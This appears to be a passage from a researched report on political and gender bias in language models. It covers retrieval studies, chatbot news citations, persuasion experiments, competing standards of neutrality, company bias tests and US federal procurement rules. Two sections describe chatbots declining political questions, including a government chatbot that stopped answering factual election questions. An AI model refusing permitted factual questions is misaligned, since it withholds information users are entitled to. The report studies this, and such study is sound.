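| Model | Neutral facts | Left-slanted | Centre-slanted | Right-slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 54.0 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37.3 | 54.3 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 37.8 | 55.1 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
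| Qwen 3 32B | 35.0 | 50.8 | 65.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 41.1 | 47.4 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.9 |

The larger versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 repeated more slanted facts from every side than the smaller versions did, by 3.1 to 12.5 points. Each figure for slanted facts has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but all six comparisons showed an increase. The larger models also wrote longer answers, but length alone does not explain the increases, because the share of neutral facts they repeated hardly changed.

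The political slant of the facts that models repeated most often changed between generations. For Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B these were right-slanted facts, while for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen 3 models they were centrist.

All eight models repeated slanted facts more often than neutral ones. The questions may explain this more simply than a bias toward slanted material would. A question about how Trump influenced an election calls for claims about influence, which are often slanted, and a short answer has little room for neutral details such as someone's age. However, in the main test on all 1,907 questions, TxGemma 9B repeated neutral facts slightly more often than slanted ones.

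Seven of the eight models repeated left-slanted facts least, the opposite of what a simple liberal preference would produce. The exception, Qwen 2 7B, repeated facts from all three sides almost equally, although Kim and colleagues had found a strong liberal leaning in it when it had to choose between two political statements. Either the leaning affects choices between opinions more than choices between facts, or the articles override it.

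The models always received the left-leaning article first, the centrist one second and the right-leaning one last, so an effect of the articles' politics can't be distinguished from an effect of their order. A model that gives more weight to later articles would favor right-slanted facts, while one that gives more weight to earlier articles would favor left-slanted facts, which nevertheless ranked lowest. Repeating the test with the articles shuffled would separate the two effects.

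The measures also record only whether a fact appears. An answer that casts doubt on a right-wing claim scores the same as one that endorses it, so a model's wording could still lean liberal.

Real searches also bring up text that nobody has selected for balance. When the researchers added one passage from the web before the three articles, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2 7B repeated fewer slanted facts from every side, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. The extra text seems to have diluted the slant but not removed it.

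### Stereotypes in the documents

Other researchers have studied whether retrieval makes models more prejudiced about social groups, and early results suggested that it can. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval could make a model less fair even when the documents were clean. *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2024) examined the parts of a RAG system separately and, according to Zhao and colleagues, identified both the retriever and the language model as main sources of bias. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reported that retrieval often increased unfairness in small models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

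Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested the influence of the documents more directly. They collected 64,142 sentences from existing bias tests, many of them in pairs such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive", so they could compare retrieval from stereotypes only, anti-stereotypes only, and a mixture of both.

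The questions came from BBQ, a test in which the right answer is often "unknown". In one item, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The score works like the bias score. It is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage that go against the stereotype.

The gender score rose in all 16 models when the prompt included ten stereotyped sentences, though the increase was statistically clear in only ten models. The score rose from 5.2 to 14.5 for GPT-3.5 and from 2.1 to 9.7 for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. Anti-stereotypical sentences lowered the score in 13 of the 16 models. The documents had much less influence when the question contained the answer.

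The mixed collection is the better test of whether retrieval itself is harmful. Compared with no retrieval, the score rose in eight models and fell in eight, and the only statistically clear change was a fall. These results do not show that retrieval from a mixed collection generally increases gender bias. Zhang and colleagues write that bias in the documents is often amplified, which is true of the collection of stereotypes.

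Three stereotyped sentences were enough to raise the score sharply, but beyond five it levelled off or fell, probably because later documents were less relevant. A keyword search returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences, 46 per cent, but gave GPT-3.5 its highest score, 17.4, compared with 11.3 and 9.8 for two searches that used embedders. As with political documents, the number of biased documents does not fully predict the answers.

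Stereotyped documents raised gender scores in Chinese as well as in English. On Chinese questions, the average score of five models rose from 9.0 to 31.8. The documents were machine translations made for the study, so they do not represent what a Chinese search would normally find.

The English documents are not typical either, because few real systems retrieve ten one-sentence stereotypes. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used ordinary passages of up to 250 words from Wikipedia and a large web collection, and got the opposite result. With five passages, the overall bias score of Llama 3 8B on three tests of stereotyping fell from 2.72 to about 2.3, and its gender score fell from 2.11 to 1.66. Bias fell in nine of the ten categories but rose for social class.

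The two studies are compatible if a model picks up stereotypes from documents that contain them and relies less on its own when the documents are about something else. Parihar and Cheng attribute the improvement to the variety of the retrieved text, but long passages with little bearing on the question might have the same effect by making the model less certain. Parihar and Cheng also ran each test only once, so small differences between categories may be noise.

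The benefit disappeared when the model had to reason step by step before answering. Parihar and Cheng blame the reasoning, but their figures point to the combination:

| | Overall score, no documents | Overall score, Wikipedia | Overall score, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

Reasoning without documents hardly changed the score. Retrieval lowered the score for direct answers but raised it when the model reasoned first, perhaps because the model used loosely related passages to argue for a stereotype. Many current chatbots both reason and search, so this combination deserves testing beyond one small model from 2024.

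### Which news sources chatbots cite

Researchers can choose the documents in an experiment, but a chatbot with live search takes them from the web. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave in about 24,000 conversations with real users between March and May 2025. Only 9 per cent of the citations led to news outlets. These news citations had a pronounced liberal skew for all three companies, although the models rarely cited unreliable outlets.

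Yang measured an outlet's politics by its audience, using scores from a panel of over 1.5 million Twitter users matched to voter records. An outlet that only Democrats shared would score −1, one that only Republicans shared would score +1, and anything below −0.33 counted as left-leaning. A neutral report from an outlet popular with Democrats therefore counted as a left-leaning source.

The skew should also be compared with a baseline, because if most large, reliable outlets have a mainly Democratic audience, a system that chose among them for quality alone would still cite left-leaning sources more often. Yang cites an earlier comparison, based on more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries, in which an AI search tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News. In that case, the language model does not seem to have added to the skew of ordinary news search.

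Which outlets a model cites may depend more on the company's search system than on the model itself. Yang compared how often models cited each news outlet, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's cited the Indian site indiatimes.com most, and Perplexity's cited the BBC most.

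*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google. Surprisingly, right-leaning searches brought up more left-leaning sources. This may be because the engines balance the slant of the query, or because outlets often write about the politicians they oppose, so a search for one side's topics can lead to the other side's coverage.

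Language models may also have their own bias. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues tested models on news articles from 2024 labeled left-leaning or right-leaning and found that the models consistently tended to cite the left-leaning ones. The title indicates that the outlet mattered more than what the article said. If so, hiding the outlet's name from a model should weaken the tendency.

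Companies have little commercial reason to correct the skew. In 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the politics of the outlets and which answer users preferred.

Evidence from 2026 is less specific about sources. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Ninety per cent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. This figure is not an estimate of political skew, because it combines all three kinds of failure and nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error.

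Each summary may be less skewed than the choice of outlets. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that browsers with built-in AI reduced the political bias of the news they summarized.

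## What skewed answers do to the people who read them

Chatbots instructed to argue for one side clearly change people's stated opinions, and part of the change can last at least a month. Ordinary answers have a much smaller effect, and some experiments detected none. Many people do not notice a slant, and noticing it does not reliably protect them. The experiments measured stated choices, not real votes or hiring decisions, and there is much less evidence on gender than on politics.

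### Ordinary answers

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments at universities. One group read Wikipedia's version. The others read factually accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative one.

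Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), their average answer was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries therefore shifted the average about half as far as the liberal ones did.

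The difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.14. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

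The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when analyzed separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each one, so the overall result needs to be replicated. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers consider the effects modest but think that frequent use could compound them. They could not test this because they measured opinions only once, right after reading.

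An earlier experiment suggested that a chatbot's default lean could affect an election. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were still the expected presidential candidates. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote down their thoughts without a chatbot. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden.

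Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. The gain was 1.5 to 2.3 points larger than in the writing group, depending on the model. The paper also reports that Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent, but this figure counts anyone who gave him more than 50 points as a full vote, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 became a Biden voter.

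It is unclear how much of the shift came from the models' politics. The estimated effect was smallest for Llama 3, which favoured Biden most, and largest for GPT-4, which favoured him least, though chance could explain the difference. Potter and colleagues did not contact the participants again, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted.

A later experiment with newer models found no effect from ordinary conversations. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most answered after a three-minute conversation with a chatbot, and a control group answered without one. For each topic, the researchers chose models that had tested as especially liberal or especially conservative. Each model behaved naturally in some conversations and was instructed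 to argue for its side in others.

The natural conversations moved participants towards the model's side by −0.2 percentage points, which is practically zero. The instructions added 10.6 points. A small natural effect is still possible, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.82 to 1.17. In the same experiment, an odds ratio of 1.48 corresponded to 3.5 points, so the upper limit corresponds to roughly

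3.5 × ln(1.17) / ln(1.48) = 1.4 points.

The results of Shu and colleagues and of Aldahoul and colleagues can both be right. A five-point scale can register a slight change of opinion that a choice between "support" and "oppose" would miss. People may also have firmer views on gun control than on the issues raised by a 1919 strike.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with web search, which people may use instead. In the study, 1,147 UK residents researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount.

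Both groups also moved towards progressive views. The estimated shift was 0.23, and using a chatbot added 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.16. The chatbots had no detectable political effect beyond that of web search, although the interval does not rule out a moderate one. Like the other experiments on ordinary answers, this one covered a single short session.

### Deliberately slanted answers

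In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as mayors dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for participants whose chatbot had the opposite political leaning to their own.

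| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the cut for veterans were statistically significant. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. A model can show similar selective emphasis when it summarises several news articles, although in this study the researchers had asked for a slant. They measured only the immediate effect.

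The largest trials asked models to be openly persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People who talked to leading models ended up about 9 to 12 points closer to the model's side, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no persuasive conversation.

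A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, a difference of 2.94 points, which implies that the conversation had an effect of about 10 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained, or roughly 4 points. The instruction that made models most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

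In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in four experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and on a Massachusetts ballot measure. They report that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real political settings. However, Aldahoul and colleagues found a large effect without telling participants about the instructions.

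Luettgau and colleagues ran a second trial, with 1,711 people, that seems to contradict these results. Telling GPT-4o to be persuasive made no difference to what participants believed. But the chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average.

Slanted text can also influence people who don't use chatbots. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested mock search pages on 2,004 people. Participants who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than those who saw no summary. The researchers chose each summary's slant, so the experiment does not measure the effect of real search engines' summaries.

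### Noticing a slant

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, only 54 per cent of the participants who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. Those who did were influenced about as much as those who didn't, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. People who notice a slant may also differ in other ways from people who don't.

Slant may be even harder to notice in a writing assistant, whose suggestions become part of the user's own text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one answer changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards.

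Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Most participants were unaware of the bias. Warning them before or after the task did not reduce the shift, according to the abstract of the published version, quoted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

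Warning people that a chatbot is biased against their own party can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the view most academic economists hold.

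Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. In this group, agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28 per cent.

The warning reduced the share of people who fully gave up the misconception from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. People who saw it wrote more and argued more, which may explain why it worked here but not with autocomplete, where users cannot argue back. Because ChatGPT was arguing against misconceptions, the warning also helped people keep false beliefs.

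Conservatives who expect bias could therefore be less influenced by a liberal lean. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, and they had also seen more slant when rating models' answers. But even with the strongest warning, nearly three quarters of the effect remained.

### From opinions to votes

The effect of chatbots on an election depends on how many people consult them about politics and how much the chatbots sway each person. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats these as separate steps, because a persuasive chatbot has no effect on people who never use it.

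Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people just after the UK's July 2024 election. They estimated that 13 per cent of eligible voters, and 32 per cent of chatbot users, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. When asked about their sources of political information, only 9 per cent named chatbots, while 54 per cent named television. These figures are now more than two years old.

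Most political use of language models is practical. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 per cent of users' political messages. Many of these concerned public services and paperwork, where a model has less opportunity to favour a party than in a debate about candidates.

Not every political answer is slanted. Aldahoul and colleagues had three language models classify the answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given in 883 real political conversations. Of these answers, 80.8 per cent were classified as neutral, 12.8 per cent as liberal and 6.5 per cent as conservative. Five newer models gave more liberal answers to the same questions, but most of their answers were still neutral.

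A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Across the three models in Potter and colleagues' experiment, the average gain for Biden over the writing group was about 1.9 points. If 13 per cent of voters had one such conversation, the average leaning of the whole electorate would move by

0.13 × 1.9 ≈ 0.25 points.

If the effect faded as it did for GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, about 0.1 points would remain after a month. This estimate is only illustrative because it combines results from two countries and assumes that voters have only one conversation. Repeated use could produce a larger shift, but there would be no shift if the effect were null, as Aldahoul and colleagues found.

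A change in stated preference also may not change how someone votes. Participants in the study by Potter and colleagues divided points between candidates months before the election, and Biden later withdrew. In the UK survey, 60 per cent of those who had used chatbots for political information said they felt no effect on their voting intentions. Most of the others said the chatbot had encouraged them to vote, which concerns turnout more than choice of party.

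### Gender

Experiments on gender more often measure what models write or choose than how people respond. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an exception, an experiment with 672 participants which found that writing with AI can reduce gender bias in hiring evaluations. Because the evaluations took place in a study, the result does not establish what recruiters would do with a model's advice on real candidates.

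*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) examines how single-word suggestions affect the stories people write with a language model. It cites earlier research which found that examples contradicting a stereotype can briefly change people's implicit biases, but that lasting change is difficult. A chatbot that makes most of its fictional lawyers women might therefore affect what its users write without much changing what they believe about lawyers.

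There is better evidence that people adopt an AI's errors in general. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 32.7 per cent of cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs, compared with 0.3 per cent where it matched. A judgement about faces is quick and has little to do with identity, so beliefs about men and women may be harder to change.

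A direct test would follow the design of Shu and colleagues. Researchers could randomly assign people to read stories with mostly female, mostly male or evenly mixed characters, then ask them about the occupations immediately and again a month later. For hiring, they could give recruiters the same applications with and without a model's scores and compare which applicants the recruiters invite.

In hiring, a skew in a model's scores can affect applicants without changing anyone's mind, for example when an employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score.

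## What an unbiased answer would be

Whether a skew is a fault depends on what the model should have answered, and people disagree about that. A model could give both sides equal shares, match the makeup or views of a population, follow the evidence, treat opposing requests alike, or decline to take a side. These standards lead to different answers even for simple requests, such as naming a famous scientist or explaining how a higher minimum wage would affect workers and businesses.

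### Equal shares

The bias score treats an even split as neutral. If 100 users ask about the minimum wage, a model that scores as neutral stresses better living standards as often as job losses. If 100 users ask it to name a famous scientist, it names 50 women and 50 men.

When two answers are equally good, nothing in the question explains why a model keeps choosing the same one, so the preference must come from the system. Expecting the model to choose each answer equally often also requires no outside data and no decision about who is right about wages. Zhao and colleagues use this standard for this reason, but they can do so only because they designed their questions to favour neither side. They state that answers to arbitrary questions need not be split equally.

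Most questions people ask were not designed that way. An even split on whether vaccines cause autism would make half the answers false. An even split also requires two sides, but people variously want to abolish the minimum wage, freeze it, link it to inflation or double it. Whoever groups these positions into two sides also decides where the middle is.

There are enough famous women scientists to fill half the answers to the scientist question. A critic could object that most famous scientists in history are men, because universities and laboratories excluded women for so long, but the user asked for a famous scientist and didn't ask for a typical one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the minimum wage question, where the two answers are claims about the world and one may have better support.

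### Matching a population

A model could instead aim for the same mix of answers as a group of people. If p is the conservative or female share of that group, and every answer falls on one side, the matching bias score is

b = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A model that scores 0 meets this standard only if the group is evenly divided. The shares below are invented:

| Group to match | Conservative or female share | Matching bias score | Gap for a model that scores 0 |
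|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 35% of whom expect mainly job losses | 35% | −0.30 | 15 percentage points |
| Working scientists | 40% | −0.20 | 10 percentage points |
| Scientists with an encyclopedia entry | 15% | −0.70 | 35 percentage points |

A model can match the public's average political position and still disagree with most people on every issue. For example, 70 per cent of the public might take the liberal side on wages and 70 per cent the conservative side on crime. A model that always gives the conservative answer on wages and the liberal one on crime would score 0 overall, as the public does, but would differ from the public by 70 percentage points on each issue.

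This standard is attractive partly on democratic grounds, since a tool that millions of people use would not favour the views of a small group. Developers can also take the target from pollsters and statistical agencies instead of inventing one. However, a majority can be wrong about the effects of a wage increase, and the makeup of a workforce can reflect past discrimination. Someone also has to choose the population, and the table gives two very different targets for the same question about scientists.

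Defenders could limit the standard to questions of value, such as whether higher pay is worth some job losses, where the majority can't be factually wrong. It would still work badly for individual users, because someone who asked once would have a 35 per cent chance of getting the minority view. Describing the division of opinion in every answer would avoid this, but then the model would be reporting the public's views instead of imitating them.

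Another approach is to ask the public whether a model's answers seem slanted, rather than using public opinion as the standard the answers should match. The political scientist Andrew Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure how slanted users find their models and adjust the models in response. This would give companies a practical way to test whether users trust a model, though it wouldn't show whether the answers are accurate.

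### Matching the evidence

A higher minimum wage can raise some workers' living standards and put others out of work, so the liberal and conservative answers can both be true. An answer based on the evidence would include both effects, their likely size and how they depend on the size of the increase, regardless of the resulting ratio of liberal to conservative answers.

People who ask factual questions usually want the facts, so giving a false claim equal space misleads them even if they find the answer fair. But someone has to decide what the evidence shows, and they may mistake their own political views for what it shows. Even reward models trained only to prefer true statements leaned left in most tests, and it is unclear how much of that lean reflects the facts.

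This is a good reason for caution, but errors about evidence can at least be corrected. A critic can point to a study that the model's answer left out or got wrong, whereas no study can prove that 50 per cent was the wrong share of conservative answers. The answer can also include how certain the findings are.

But the standard leaves a lot undecided. Research can estimate how many jobs would be lost if wages were raised, but it can't determine whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs. On the scientist question, the evidence only rules out people who are not scientists or not famous. Marie Curie and Albert Einstein both qualify, and a model that named Einstein every time would make no factual error.

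### Equal treatment

Under this standard, a model should give equally good help with mirrored requests. If one user wants a persuasive essay for a higher minimum wage and another wants one against it, the essays should be equally thorough. If users ask for profiles of Curie and Einstein, the profiles should be equally detailed and admiring. The standard does not cover whom to name when the user leaves the choice open.

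People can apply this standard without knowing the right answer, which makes it attractive to companies with users of every political persuasion. Anthropic also defends it on the ground that a model fails to help people form their own judgements if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's test checks whether the two responses provide evidence of similar strength. When one side has much better evidence, a model could make them match only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one.

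Part of the answer is to require equal effort for each side instead of equally convincing results. A lawyer with a weak case can work as hard as one with a strong case and still have less to present. Anthropic asks Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints", not all, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. But a grader who sees two essays of unequal strength has to work out whether the model tried less hard on the weaker one or had weaker evidence for it.

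### Declining to take a side

A model can decline to take a side by refusing to answer or by describing the dispute without giving a verdict. If asked about the minimum wage, it could summarise the research and the main arguments, then leave the conclusion to the user. If asked to name a scientist, it would be unreasonable to refuse, but the model could offer several names, including both men and women, or ask which field the user has in mind.

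The argument for restraint is that a chatbot can repeat the same opinion about wages to millions of people, far more than one person would reach, and experiments have found that chatbots can change what people think. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models for traits such as answering in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative.

Refusing to answer also withholds information, and the choice of which topics to refuse can itself be political. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a chatbot that the US government launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted some of President Donald Trump's false claims, including that he had won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still contradicted Trump on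 other matters. Who won the election is a question of fact, so the chatbot got worse when judged by the evidence, even though the change would be an improvement if neutrality meant silence.

A model could decline to give opinions but still report facts. This works fairly well for the minimum wage, but less well where people disagree about which questions are factual.

Restraint can also be hard to tell apart from equal treatment. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a subsample of 250 prompts, it sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed although one was a polite, neutral reply that did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and the original grader differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

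### Company definitions and self-tests

OpenAI sets out its intended standard in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2025, the company described the standard as objectivity by default, with the user in control. OpenAI turned this into a test that counts five kinds of response as biased:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- repeating and amplifying the user's slant
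- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- stressing one side where several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The list combines several standards. A model should discuss the subject without giving an opinion. It should also present both sides, but only where both are legitimate, and someone has to judge when they are.

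The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), and even the responses that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier models. The scores combine how often bias occurs with how severe it is, so 0.107 does not mean that 10.7 per cent of answers were biased.

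Charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. The test did not include web search, so the results do not cover how models choose news sources, a choice that skewed liberal in Yang's study of citations.

OpenAI wrote the definition, the questions and the example responses, and used its own model to grade the answers. An outside test by The Washington Post produced a much less favourable result. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT mostly gave only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI's definition would normally count such answers as one-sided coverage, so a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Post tested a newer model with different questions, and either could have affected the result.

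Anthropic based its published test on equal treatment. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses to each pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

The measures rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness and Llama 4 lowest, yet Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31 per cent of its responses, more often than Gemini did. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46 per cent. A higher rate is not always better, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it.

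The choice of grader made little difference to most individual results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. This agreement shows that the graders apply the rules consistently, but the rules could still be wrong.

The test conditions also differed between models. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts (instructions given to a model before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to behave in ways that Anthropic considers even-handed, which may explain some of its five-point lead over GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can affect the scores and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

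### The US executive order

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy, but not for those that companies sell to the public. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, which is close to the evidence standard. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

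Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A deliberate slant can therefore be acceptable if the vendor discloses it, which it can do by publishing documents such as the system prompt or its test results. The word "intentionally" also makes it doubtful that the ban covers a lean that a model picked up unintentionally from its training text.

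On the minimum wage, a model could comply by reporting the evidence and giving no verdict. The scientist question is harder because the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an ideological dogma and defines it to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A developer who trained a model to name equal numbers of women and men might break this rule, while one who left a strong male skew alone might not. However, the order's own example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of real historical figures, which is a factual error, whereas naming Marie Curie is not.

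Trump argued in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Critics replied that calling one side's ideas dogma is itself partisan. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with an earlier one in which President Joe Biden warned that AI could deepen existing inequities and called for protection against discrimination.

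In December 2025, budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He required them to put both principles into new contracts and update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a technical summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, but Vought prescribed no particular test or passing score. His version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

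Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. When there is no common definition of an unbiased answer, a vendor that evaluates itself can choose the test on which its model does best.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, then wrote its own contract clause. A draft from March 2026 banned partisan or ideological judgments and mentioned DEI by name. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government could have treated companies' tests for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, as ideological. By August, the "unbiased AI principles" were among the main issues technology companies raised in their comments (Will, 2026, *Revised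 GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and is much milder. It drops the ban on ideological judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that significantly increases bias in a model's outputs.

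The clause doesn't define ideological content. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but fears that officials could label content ideological to exclude a vendor. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman welcomes the changes and sees them as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was. Vendors must still provide documents related to the principles on request.

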